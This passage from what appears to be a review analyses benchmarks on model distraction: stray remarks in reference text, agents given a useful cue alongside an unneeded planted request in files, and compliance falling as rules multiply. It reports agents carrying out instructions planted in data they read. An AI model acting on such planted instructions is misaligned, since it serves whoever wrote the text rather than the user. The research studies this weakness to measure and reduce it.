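To look for the cause, Su and colleagues measured how probable different models found a distracted reply. They used perplexity, which for a reply of $N$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$ is:

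$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model gave the tokens an average probability of about one in four, using the geometric mean. Lower values mean the text is closer to what the model would write.

The researchers took 131 of the worst failures by Qwen3-235B and paired each with a correct reply by Gemini 3 Pro. They calculated the perplexity of both replies under six smaller Qwen3 models. The ratio of the two perplexities measures how much less predictable the distracted reply is under each model.

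| Model | Correct reply | Distracted reply | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.33 | 11.96 | 2.24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.98 | 15.27 | 2.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.85 | 8.77 | 1.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.00 | 5.80 | 1.45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.37 | 4.46 | 1.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.85 | 3.69 | 1.30 |

Su and colleagues conclude that the boundary between robust and distracted behaviour erodes as models grow. The ratio does shrink, although even at 32 billion parameters the models on average assigned the correct reply a higher probability. Writing style could also explain the shrinkage, because Qwen3-235B wrote all the distracted replies and a Google model wrote all the correct ones. Larger Qwen3 models probably write more like Qwen3-235B, so they might assign its replies a higher probability regardless of how those replies handled the stray remarks. Adding correct replies written by Qwen3-235B would show how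 much of the shrinkage is due to style.

### Reasoning and further training

Reasoning before answering made the ordinary ("dense") Qwen3 models worse, up to the largest at 32 billion parameters, but helped all three of the family's mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The smallest of those three has 30 billion parameters in total, about as many as the largest dense model, so total size alone can't explain the difference. Su and colleagues caution that they had no dense models to compare with the larger mixture-of-experts models. Over-reading is compatible with either effect, since longer reasoning gives a model more time both to invent a purpose for a remark and to notice who it was for.

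The training experiment gives better support to the idea that over-reading is a habit. Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 new items with Group Relative Policy Optimization, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several replies to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The score was the share of the five checks that a reply met. All the training items put the instruction and the text in one message, but the pass rate rose for every placement:

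| Place of the instruction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Same message as the text | 54.0% | 66.0% |
| Later message | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| System prompt | 60.0% | 75.5% |

The paper's headline gain of "15.5%" is the system-prompt result and is measured in percentage points. The model's scores on two general tests of instruction-following rose slightly, so training had not simply made it less likely to follow instructions. However, the same process produced the training and test items, so part of the gain may come from learning what Gemini's stray remarks look like.

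This experiment also weakens the perplexity explanation. Training raised Qwen3-8B's ratio only from 1.45 to 1.51, yet its average pass rate rose from 59% to 69%. That is higher than the 0.6B model's 66%, even though the smaller model's ratio was 2.24. A model can evidently ignore stray remarks without assigning especially low probability to distracted replies.

### How much the scaling result can bear

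Gemini 3 Pro wrote the text, the correct reply and the five checks for each item in a single step. This keeps them consistent, but it also means the standard for what a user would want came from one model. Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the models tested, and it may have had an advantage on items it wrote. People checked the scoring questions, but that does not show that people who send such requests would agree with the answers.

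OpenAI's GPT-4o judged all the replies. Its instructions listed the hidden remarks and told it to check whether the model "fell for them", which may have made it more likely to judge that the model had obeyed them. Su and colleagues audited 200 judgments for each of a selection of models and found the judge reliable, but they don't report how often they agreed with it.

More importantly, the paper reports no results for the same texts with the remarks removed. In the server-failure item, a numbered list is a natural way to set out names and times, so a model that tends to use lists would fail the check even if the manager's comment had no effect on it. If larger Qwen3 models format their replies more heavily, some of the apparent distraction is just their usual formatting. Some of the remarks are also a poor fit for a test of harmless text, since five of the 38 kinds that the paper lists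 claim authority over the model or try to change its task.

The trend comes mainly from one family, Qwen3, and the models at its two ends differ in design as well as size, because the 235B model is a mixture of experts. Leading commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro generally did better than the open ones, though none was fully robust. It is safer to conclude that greater capability did not fix over-reading in Qwen3 than that it causes over-reading.

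### A useful note beside a useless one

DistractionIF rewards a model for ignoring every instruction in the reference text, but an agent that did this would often be useless. A coding agent has to read a project's notes to learn which version to install or where to save a file. In *No More, No Less* (May 2026), Mavali, Pape and colleagues therefore test whether an agent can follow one note and ignore the one next to it. They argue that an agent that obeys every note looks capable when all the notes are useful, and one that ignores every note looks robust when all of them are useless.

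Their Task Alignment Benchmark adapts 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work by typing commands. The researchers cut details from each instruction until Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 could no longer solve the task. They then put the missing details back as a cue in a file or command output that agents normally read during the task, and added an unneeded request beside it. They left out six tasks that Claude could still solve without the cue. In one remaining task, the user wants lost records recovered from a database. The cue is that a log file is corrupted and that there are 11 records in all. The unneeded request is to save the operating system's kernel version to a file, which is harmless but unrelated to the records.

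The score multiplies two rates. Cue use is how often an agent solves a task after seeing the cue, counting only tasks that it can solve from full instructions. Resistance is how often it leaves the distractor alone after seeing it. These are some of the results for ten models, in per cent:

| Model | Original tasks solved | Cue use | Resistance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73 | 85 | 27 | 23 |
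| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 77 | 94 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 | 75 | 12 | 9 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51 | 66 | 50 | 33 |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31 | 72 | 52 | 37 |

The agents often did both what the user wanted and the unneeded errand, as we would expect if they took stray instructions as meant for them. In the database task, GPT-5.5 listed saving the kernel version among the requirements, and Gemini 3.1 Pro called it a secondary task and planned to do it first. Claude Opus 4.7 declined on the grounds that the request had not come from the user. That can't be its whole reason, because it followed the cue, which hadn't come from the user either.

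Mavali and colleagues then varied how closely the distractor matched the task. One task is to recover lost changes to a personal website, and its distractor is an instruction to save a list of installed Python packages. In the most distant version, the stated reason is a general policy that requires such a list before any work starts. A closer version mentions troubleshooting in "this web application repository", and in the closest the stated reason is that the list will help restore the recent edits. Across the benchmark, MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of the distant distractors, 68% of the closer ones and 50% of the closest. Qwen-3.6-35B showed the same trend.

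In the website example, the distant version is the most forceful because it presents the list as compulsory, while the closest version gives a reason connected with what the user wants. If that is typical, an apparent connection to the job influences these agents more than a commanding tone does. Removing the cue also made both models less likely to carry out the distractor, by 9 to 19 points. A useful note seems to make the instruction next to it more credible.

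### Is the model serving the user?

Acting on an ambiguous remark can be a reasonable guess about what the user wants. Someone who pastes in a draft marked "revise this paragraph" and asks for a polish may well want that paragraph revised. Someone who forwards a manager's request for a numbered list in the weekly summary might be the person writing that summary. DistractionIF counts both guesses as failures. The prompt used to write its single-message items called for remarks that people would "subconsciously want to follow", so a human assistant might fail some of these items too.

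A similar defence applies to the agents in Mavali and colleagues' tests. Their instructions are incomplete, and the missing details are in a note that the user never mentioned. Once the note has proved reliable, an agent has some reason to trust the request beside it, particularly if that request claims to help with the job. Saving an unneeded file also does little harm, whereas leaving out a needed one could spoil the work. The same defence would not help the refund agent, because a customer who receives a block of code is worse off.

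A tester could check whether a model is serving the user or over-reading by putting the same manager's comment in two prompts that differ only in what the user wants. In one, the user says that the extracted details are for the manager's weekly summary. In the other, the user says that the comments under the log are for other people. A model trying to serve the user will follow the manager's comment and write a numbered list only for the first prompt, while a model that over-reads will do so for both. The original prompt leaves the matter open, so the tester would have to ask people who send such requests which reply they prefer.

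Neither benchmark includes this pair, but a side experiment by Mavali and colleagues comes close. They added reminders of the instructions to what the agent reads. In a single run with GPT-5.4 mini, the share of trials in which the agent carried out the distractor fell from 65% to 15%, while cue use stayed at about 63%. Repeating a request adds no information about what the user wants, so it should not have changed the behavior of an agent that had judged the extra file useful. Over-reading is therefore the likelier explanation, at least for that model. With MiniMax-M2.7, the reminders raised resistance from about 50% to 75%, but cue use fell from 66% to 55%, so that agent also became worse at following the notes it needed.

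## The case that the number of rules matters more than their relevance

On a third view of distraction, too many rules can make a model fail even when its prompt contains nothing it should ignore. Every rule is clear and intended, and the model can follow any one of them alone. But a single reply has to satisfy them all, and the model breaks a larger share of them as their number grows. If this is right, an operator who wants better compliance should cut the number of rules, and which ones they cut matters less.

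### The arithmetic of many rules

Suppose that a model obeys each applicable rule with probability $p$, and that breaking one rule makes it neither more nor less likely to break another. It then obeys two rules together with probability $p\times p$, three with probability $p\times p\times p$, and so on:

$$P(\text{all }n\text{ rules})=p^n$$

If a model follows each of $n$ rules with probability $p$, independently of the others, it has an even chance of a perfect reply when $p^n = 1/2$, so $p=(1/2)^{1/n}$. With 80 rules, $p$ is about 0.991, which means breaking any given rule only about once in 116 replies.

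| Applicable rules | Per-rule rate needed for an even chance | All-rules rate if the per-rule rate is 95% | All-rules rate if the per-rule rate is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 89.1% | 74% | 94% |
| 12 | 94.4% | 54% | 89% |
| 20 | 96.6% | 36% | 82% |
| 40 | 98.3% | 13% | 67% |
| 80 | 99.1% | 2% | 45% |
| 160 | 99.6% | 0.03% | 20% |

The formula holds for any person or model that makes occasional, unrelated mistakes. A researcher can therefore show that a model is overloaded only if the per-rule rate also falls as rules are added. To attribute that fall to the number of rules, the researcher must also show that the added rules weren't harder and didn't interfere with each other.

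### Up to 500 words in one report

Models follow a smaller share of the rules as the number of rules grows, at least when the numbers are large. The test with the widest range is IFScale (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025), in which each prompt asked for a business report containing every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews the results and reports that the best of 20 models included only 68% of the words when there were 500.

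Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of words, then got worse quickly and became erratic. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined linearly. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially, fast at first and then more slowly. When the lists were long, most errors were words the model left out. With 150 to 200 words, models missed those near the end of the list noticeably more often than those near the beginning, but with the longest lists they missed words evenly throughout.

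These models are now old, and lengthening the list in this test also makes the writing harder. Jaroslawicz and colleagues chose words that were hard for a small model to predict, and they asked for a new reply if a model returned a bare list or an incoherent report. Kutomanov objects that each word therefore has to fit into one sensible text with all the others. A writer who remembered every word might still struggle to work 500 awkward ones into a report.

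### Predicting compliance from the number of rules

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of rules while keeping the task the same. Its benchmark, ManyIFEval, has 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and adds between one and ten rules to each. The 15 types of rule cover things like required words, length, bullet points and capital letters. The researchers left out contradictory combinations and used programs to check every rule.

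According to Kutomanov's summary, GPT-4o's per-rule rate fell from 94% with one rule to 85% with ten, while its all-rules rate fell from 94% to 21%. If the per-rule rate had stayed at 94%, the all-rules rate would have been about 54%, since $0.94^{10}\approx0.54$. At 85%, the formula gives 20%, close to the observed 21%. So somewhat more than half of the drop in the all-rules rate comes from multiplication alone, and the rest comes from GPT-4o following each rule less reliably.

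Harada and colleagues then tried to predict the all-rules rate in several ways. These are the average errors of three of them for six models, in percentage points:

| Basis of the prediction | Error with 5 rules | Error with 10 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each rule's success rate when it is the only rule | 21 | 34 |
| Multiply each rule's success rate when it appears with the other rules | 4 | 2 |
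| Use only the number of rules | 4 | 2 |

The large errors in the top row confirm that a model follows a rule less reliably alongside other rules than alone. Multiplying the rates measured alongside other rules worked well, as it should if failures are roughly independent. The bottom row comes from a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It used no information about which rules were in the prompt, yet it did as well as the predictions that used each rule's own rate.

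This is good evidence for the view, but only about averages. Each figure compares the predicted and actual rates across many prompts with different combinations of rules, so easy and hard combinations cancel out. An operator has one set of rules, which may be much easier or harder than the average set of that size. The regression was also less accurate outside the range it was fitted to. When the researchers fitted it to prompts with up to five rules, its predictions for ten rules were off by 15 points on average.

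StyleMBPP, a second benchmark by the same researchers, shows how much the particular combination of rules can matter. It adds up to six style rules to short programming problems. When the only rule was a limit on line length, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. With the other five rules present, the rates were 20% and 2%. Two of those five rules, adding a licence notice and describing each function in words, put ordinary prose into the code. A drop this steep is more likely due to long lines of prose than to the number of rules alone.

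The models' programs passed their tests about as often with six style rules as with one, so the extra rules did not harm the programming itself. Models that reason before answering also did better than comparable models that do not. In its working notes, DeepSeek-R1 went through the rules one at a time to plan its answer.

Harada and colleagues also found that a model is a poor judge of this kind of test. For prompts with ten rules, their programs found that 21% of responses followed every rule, while GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave a figure of 66%. A study that relies on such a judge could miss much of the decline.

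### From 10 rules to 160

Ten rules are few compared with the 60 in the refund agent's prompt. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested prompts with 10 to 160 rules. Each prompt asked for a short essay. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, the number of paragraphs, the first word, the closing sentence, and a ban on exclamation marks. Each of the other rules required or banned a particular word. Programs checked the replies, and every figure below is the share of 160 replies that obeyed every rule.

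| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 or 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

Eliav writes that perfect replies fall to zero by 80 rules for every model. This is nearly true, but at 80 rules Gemini Flash still produced three perfect replies and Qwen 27B produced one. At 120 rules, none of the five models produced any.

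Multiplying a constant per-rule success rate cannot alone explain these results. If Claude Sonnet 5 had kept the rate implied by its score with ten rules, about 99.4%, it would have written a perfect reply 77% of the time with 40 rules and 60% of the time with 80. It actually did so 24% of the time with 40 rules and never with 80. The five fixed rules are also harder than the word rules, so the average rule gets easier as the list grows, and the model should have done better than the formula predicts. Qwen 27B is the exception, with scores close to the formula's predictions of 35% for 20 rules, 12% for 40 and 1.4% for 80.

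The number of rules may not be the only thing that makes a long list difficult. The essay has a fixed range of lengths, so each required word leaves less room for everything else, and each banned word removes a way of saying the rest. The share of perfect replies also does not measure how bad the failures were, because a reply that obeys 79 of 80 rules counts the same as one that obeys ten.

Eliav also varied how the prompt presented the rules, using bullet points, plain text, prose or a table, and placing them in the system prompt or in the user's message. None of this prevented the collapse. At 160 rules, moving the list to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's per-rule rate by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7. The format mattered little, except that Gemini Flash did much worse with prose and tables from 40 rules up. Many of its failed replies contained no essay, only a fragment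 of what looked like the model checking its rules. (A separate experiment in the same paper tests the length of the context instead of the number of rules.)

### Rules that cannot get in each other's way

In all these tests, the rules apply to the same piece of writing, so adding one can make the others harder to follow. In a single-author preprint from October 2026, the independent researcher Kutomanov designed a task that avoids this. The model gets a meaningless stream of one-syllable nouns and a list of substitutions, such as replacing every "lake" with "stone", and must copy the text with the substitutions made. Each rule affects only its own word, and no replacement is a word that another rule changes, so following one rule never alters what another requires.

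A program works out the correct text and compares the model's copy with it line by line. Each place where a word needs replacing counts as one trial. If the model drops or adds a word, this can lower the score only for that line.

Kutomanov defines instruction capacity as the number of rules at which a model still makes a given share of replacements correctly. After 2,958 requests to GPT-4o mini and 642,430 trials, the estimated capacity for a 95% share was 37 or 38 rules. When every word in the text needed replacing, it was 18 or 19.

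A model with a capacity of 37 rules in this sense may still fail to follow all 37 at once. If each rule came up only once and failures were independent, a model with 95% accuracy on each rule would follow all of them about 15% of the time, since $0.95^{37}\approx0.15$.

Since these rules cannot clash, the result is good evidence that a longer list can lower the per-rule rate by itself. But it comes from one small model released in 2024 and a task unlike ordinary work. The difference between the two capacities also suggests that the number of rules is only part of what makes the task hard, since the model does worse with the same list when more of the text needs changing. Kutomanov also found regular effects of the length of the text, the position of a word in it and the position of a rule in the list.

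### Fifteen models and up to 12 rules

The most detailed measurements come from *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), a single-author preprint from August. It introduces Constraint Saturation Evaluation, a benchmark of 4,527 prompts, each containing one to 12 rules drawn from 36 types. A typical prompt asks for a short essay about renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

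A program draws the rules at random and discards combinations that no text could satisfy. It discards about 32% of combinations of four rules and about 98% of combinations of 12. The rules appear in random order, and their settings, such as the required number of words, come from the same ranges regardless of the number of rules. Other programs check the replies, and they made 369,753 checks across 15 models.

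Averaged over the models, the per-rule rate with $k$ rules closely follows a simple formula:

$$\text{per-rule rate}(k)=72.0\%\times0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Each added rule lowers the rate to about 92% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this formula to prompts with up to eight rules, and it predicted the rates for nine to 12 rules with an average error of 0.2 points. With eight rules, the rate was 40.7%. The all-rules rate fell much faster, from 70.7% with one rule to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with 12.

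The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Per-rule rate, 1 rule | 4 rules | 8 rules | 12 rules | Rules at which the all-rules rate first falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 |
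| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |

The rates are far lower than in Eliav's test because the rules are much harder. They include making every word in a reply unique, hitting an exact number of characters, and giving the sentences word counts that read the same forwards and backwards. Vasileva concludes that performance is reliable only up to five or six rules, but that limit applies to rules this hard. An agent may be able to follow more than six rules like "refund the original payment method".

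Some of the decline also comes from limits on response length, which cause a different kind of failure from losing track of the rules. Most models had a limit of 4,096 tokens, and reasoning counted toward it. Raising Claude 4.7 Opus's limit to 16,384 moved it from tenth place to second. In another experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate of following all the rules fell below half at three rules, but with a larger limit this didn't happen until five.

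The type of rule mattered as well as the number. The success rate for rules about structure, such as the number of sentences, fell about twice as fast as the rate for rules about particular words or letters. Models obeyed a ban on a single word almost as often in a prompt with many rules as when it was the only rule. As the list grew, they did worst on rules they had to track throughout the reply, such as never repeating a word. Still, even on the easiest third of the prompts, models followed every rule only about 1.5% of the time once there were nine to 12 rules, so choosing easy rules delayed the collapse without preventing it.

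### Why 5.7% is higher than the formula predicts

With eight rules and a per-rule rate of 40.7%, the formula from the start of this section gives an all-rules rate of $0.407^8$, or about 0.08%. The observed rate was 5.7%, roughly 75 times as high. Much of this gap comes from applying the formula to an average, so it is weaker evidence against independence than it appears.

Take two imaginary models. One obeys each rule 80% of the time, and the other 1% of the time. Their average per-rule rate is 40.5%, and the eighth power of that is 0.07%. But the better model gets all eight rules right in about 17% of replies and the worse one practically never does, so their average all-rules rate is about 8.4%. In general, for $M$ models with per-rule rates $p_1,\dots,p_M$:

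$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m^{\,8}\;\ge\;\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m\right)^{8}$$

The two sides are equal only if every model has the same rate. Raising each model's actual rate to the eighth power and averaging across the 15 models gives 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three quarters of that.

Differences between rules have the same effect within each model. A prompt with eight easy rules has a good chance of a perfect reply, while one with two or three very hard rules has almost none. Averaged over such prompts, the share of perfect replies is higher than the average per-rule rate suggests.

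The rest of the gap comes from failures that occur together. Vasileva measured this with the phi coefficient, $\varphi$, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. If a model obeys rule $i$ with probability $p_i$ and rule $j$ with probability $p_j$ when both are in the prompt, then

$$P(\text{both})=p_ip_j+\varphi\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}$$

A value of zero means the outcomes are independent. Across 601 pairs of rules, the average was 0.067, and just over half of the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The highest values, around 0.5, were for pairs that depend on the same feature of the reply. For example, a five-letter acrostic needs five sentences, so a six-sentence reply breaks both the acrostic rule and a rule requiring exactly five sentences.

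Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent. That is fair for a typical pair of rules, but small correlations add up over a long list. If eight rules each have a success rate of 40.7% and every pair has a correlation of 0.067, a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial) gives about a 0.5% chance that all eight succeed, more than six times the chance if they were fully independent.

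The 0.067 figure also leaves out some of the clearest cases of joint failure, because Vasileva took the median across models for each pair. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer about half of the possible prompts they failed, and a refusal breaks many rules at once. In about 27% of its replies, DeepSeek V4 Pro did not mark its answer as the prompt required, so the programs also checked its rough working.

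### The conflict explanation

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, attribute part of the decline to tension between rules. They distinguish hard conflicts, where no reply can satisfy both rules, from soft conflicts, where satisfying both is difficult, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating any word. More rules mean more pairs that might conflict. A prompt with 10 rules has 45 pairs, and one with 60 has 1,770.

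The ScaledIF benchmark gives 538 questions ten rules each, then removes rules at random to make versions with eight, six, four and two. The researchers excluded hard conflicts. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the best of the five models they tested, followed 88% of the rules when given two and 66% when given ten.

To measure soft conflict, Elder and colleagues gave the model every pair of rules from a prompt without the others and sampled several replies. Let $c_{ij}$ be how often the model broke at least one of rules $i$ and $j$. The conflict score of a prompt with $k$ rules is

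$$c=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\ne j}c_{ij}$$

The average score rose with the number of rules, and prompts with higher scores had lower per-rule rates:

| Rules | Average conflict score | Correlation with the per-rule rate after revision | Score divided by $k-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | −0.79 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.67 | −0.63 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 1.17 | −0.46 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 1.59 | −0.42 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 2.03 | −0.37 | 0.23 |

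Elder and colleagues take the rising score as a sign that larger sets of rules contain more conflict. But the formula sums $k(k-1)$ terms, because it counts each pair in both orders, and divides by only $k$. The score would therefore rise in proportion to $k-1$ even if every pair were equally difficult. The last column removes this effect, and its values stay flat as $k$ grows.

The score also counts ordinary failures as conflict. A model that obeys each of two unrelated rules 88% of the time will break at least one of them in 23% of replies, because $1-0.88^2\approx0.23$. That matches the figures in the last column, so the scores are about what one would expect with no conflict. The correlations have a similar weakness, because a prompt full of hard rules will have a high score and a low per-rule rate whether or not the rules clash. To isolate conflict, the researchers would need to compare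 how often a model obeys both rules with the rate predicted from its success on each rule alone.

This experiment neither establishes nor refutes the conflict explanation. If the number of rules is what matters, replacing one rule with an equally hard one should change nothing, and removing any rule should help the others by about the same amount. If conflict is what matters, two prompts with the same number of equally hard rules could produce very different results, and removing one of a conflicting pair should help much more than removing a rule that conflicts with nothing.

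Kutomanov's substitutions support the first prediction, because the model got worse with rules that cannot clash. The line-length rule in StyleMBPP supports the second, if the licence notice and function descriptions made the lines too long.

Vasileva argues that the weak correlations rule out interference between pairs of rules, and that no choice of rules would therefore prevent the collapse. The correlations are evidence against one kind of interference, in which a model follows one rule at the expense of another, because that would make $\varphi$ negative and only one pair was below −0.05. But one rule could make another harder to follow in every reply without this showing in the correlations. If a licence notice lowers the success rate for line length from 99% to 20%, $\varphi$ can still be zero, because it is calculated relative to the lower rate. Testing for this kind of interference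 would require comparing the line-length rate in prompts with and without the notice, with the total number of rules held constant.

Vasileva gave three models five tries at each prompt and counted a success if any try obeyed every rule. This increased the number of rules the models could handle by one or two, only about two fifths of the improvement expected if the tries were independent. The models tended to fail the same prompts repeatedly, so something about the particular rules in a prompt matters, though it could as easily be one very hard rule as a clash between rules.

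The other remedies also had modest effects. Asking a model to plan before writing did not help. A second pass to check and correct the reply raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's all-rules rate by 11.5 points and GPT-5.5's by 3.7, but did not raise Claude 4.7 Opus's. Elder and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B write five revisions of each reply and pick the best. With ten rules, this raised the per-rule rate from 66% to 70%. When a program picked the best revision instead, the rate reached 75%, so part of the difficulty was that the model could not reliably tell which rules its replies had broken.

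### Every rule applied

In all the experiments in this section, every rule in the prompt applied to the reply. The experiments varied the number of rules but not their relevance, so they cannot show which matters more. This limitation is important for agents. Harada and colleagues and Vasileva both say they did not test conditional rules.

The refund agent has 60 rules, but only six apply when the customer returns a kettle. If an agent gets each applicable rule right 99% of the time, it would get all six right 94% of the time, compared with 55% if all 60 applied. The 54 inapplicable rules don't count toward $n$ in $p^n$. They can do harm only by lowering $p$ for the other six, or by leading the agent to act on a rule that does not apply. If they lowered $p$ from 99% to 97%, the chance of getting all six right would fall from 94% to 83%.

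Extra rules might lower compliance by making the applicable ones harder to find. Kutomanov describes MMMT-IF, an earlier test by Epstein and colleagues in which requirements build up over a conversation of up to 20 turns, with as many as six in force at once. Repeating all of them at the end raised the share that models obeyed by an average of 22.3 points. The number of requirements had not changed, so much of the difficulty must have been in finding them.

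The closest thing to an inapplicable rule in these experiments is a ban on a word the model would not have used anyway. Models almost always obey such bans in long lists, but none of the researchers report whether the bans make the other rules harder to follow.

Real agent prompts, such as those Qi and colleagues collected for AgentIF, mix applicable and inapplicable rules. They found that models rarely follow very long instructions perfectly, and suggest splitting a task into smaller ones with shorter instructions. However, they didn't add or remove rules within a prompt. Prompts with more constraints are usually also longer and written for more complicated jobs, and any of these differences could make them harder to follow.

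## The case that stronger models now ignore irrelevant text, and the replies

According to the fourth view, distraction by irrelevant facts was a weakness of early models, and strong models now ignore text unrelated to their task. If so, an operator with a good enough model could stop worrying about what else is in the prompt. Much of the evidence on irrelevant facts does come from models that have long since been replaced. For example, code-davinci-002 subtracted the mother's rent, and o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis. The view concerns only irrelevant text, so it is compatible with the finding that even GPT-5.5 breaks many rules when 12 hard ones apply at once.

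### Averages that barely move

Zhang and colleagues provide the best support for this view. They put about 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard open-ended questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by +0.3, +0.6, 0.0 and −0.9 points respectively. In 2023, a single irrelevant sentence lowered code-davinci-002's accuracy on easy arithmetic by more than 16 points, even with the best single-run prompt. The comparison is not quite fair, because the invented words contain no numbers that a model could wrongly use in a calculation.

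*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports newer results for distractors that do contain one. It used only the hardest variants from GSM-IC, the 2023 benchmark of school maths problems with an added sentence. In these variants, the sentence is on topic, involves someone connected with the problem and has a number in a plausible range. Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 all maintained high accuracy, however long they reasoned, but Gema and colleagues consider even these distractors easy. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues used GSM-NoOp, the benchmark with the kiwis, so their results don't show whether newer models still make that mistake.

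The logic puzzles of Islam and colleagues also seem at first to support this case. Five open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) solved every valid puzzle with 128 idle rules mixed in: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5 9B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 3 27B. Seven other models fell below 95% at some point as idle rules were added. Strength doesn't explain which models failed, since DeepSeek-R1 14B dropped to 65% with 64 idle rules while the smaller Mistral 7B never went below 95%.

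A perfect score here is also easier to get than it sounds. Each setting had only 20 puzzles, and 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 84%. A more serious problem is that the correct answer to every one of these puzzles is "True", so a model that always answered "True" would look immune to distraction. Some of the models may be close to that. In another part of the study, one premise contradicted a link in the chain, and the expected answer was "Indeterminate". Gemma 3 27B never gave that answer in 320 attempts, and Mistral Small 3.2 gave it once. The prompt didn't tell models to use "Indeterminate" for contradictions, so this doesn't prove that the two models default to "True", but it makes their perfect scores weaker evidence. The score of gpt-oss-20b is better evidence, because that model answered "Indeterminate" to 72.5% of the contradictory puzzles it was given.

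Some average scores also change when irrelevant text is added. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the invented words lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on SimpleQA by 5.9 points and raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score on GPQA by 8.5. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found larger losses in models from 2025. They added a random document or a random chat history to tasks from 11 datasets and took the harmonic mean of the scores, which gives most weight to the lowest. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document and to 62.5 with a random chat history.

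One of the 11 datasets is the retail part of τ-bench, the test that the refund agent's rules come from. On it, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 74.8 to 70.4 with the document, but to 40.0 with the chat. Stronger models did tend to lose less to random documents. In relative terms, the overall score fell 9.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, although it also fell 25.3% for DeepSeek-R1 itself.

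### Gains that cancel losses

Zhang and colleagues do not think their averages show that models are robust, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. They therefore also report instability, the average of $|\Delta_i|$, where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the success rate on question $i$.

Let $s_{i0}$ be the probability that a model answers question $i$ correctly with nothing added, and $s_{ij}$ the probability when passage $j$ comes first. With $M$ passages, the change for that question is

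$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}s_{ij}-s_{i0}$$

A second measure, worst-tail degradation, covers only the questions that suffer most. Sort the changes for all $N$ questions from the largest loss to the largest gain, $\Delta_{(1)}\le\Delta_{(2)}\le\dots\le\Delta_{(N)}$, and take the worst $K$ per cent, which is $m=\lceil KN/100\rceil$ questions. Then

$$\mathcal{W}_K=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\Delta_{(\ell)}$$

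Zhang and colleagues use $K=10$, so with 500 questions this is the average loss on the worst 50.

Suppose the refund agent faces only two kinds of request, and someone adds ten pages about volcanoes to its prompt:

| Request | Success with nothing added | Success with the volcanoes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a kettle | 90% | 60% | −30 points |
| Refund a pair of shoes | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
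| Average | 70% | 70% | 0 |

Overall accuracy is unchanged. Instability is $(30+30)/2=30$ points, and the worst-tail degradation for the worse half of the requests is also 30. The agent is much worse than before for customers with kettles, but an operator who looks only at the bottom row won't see this.

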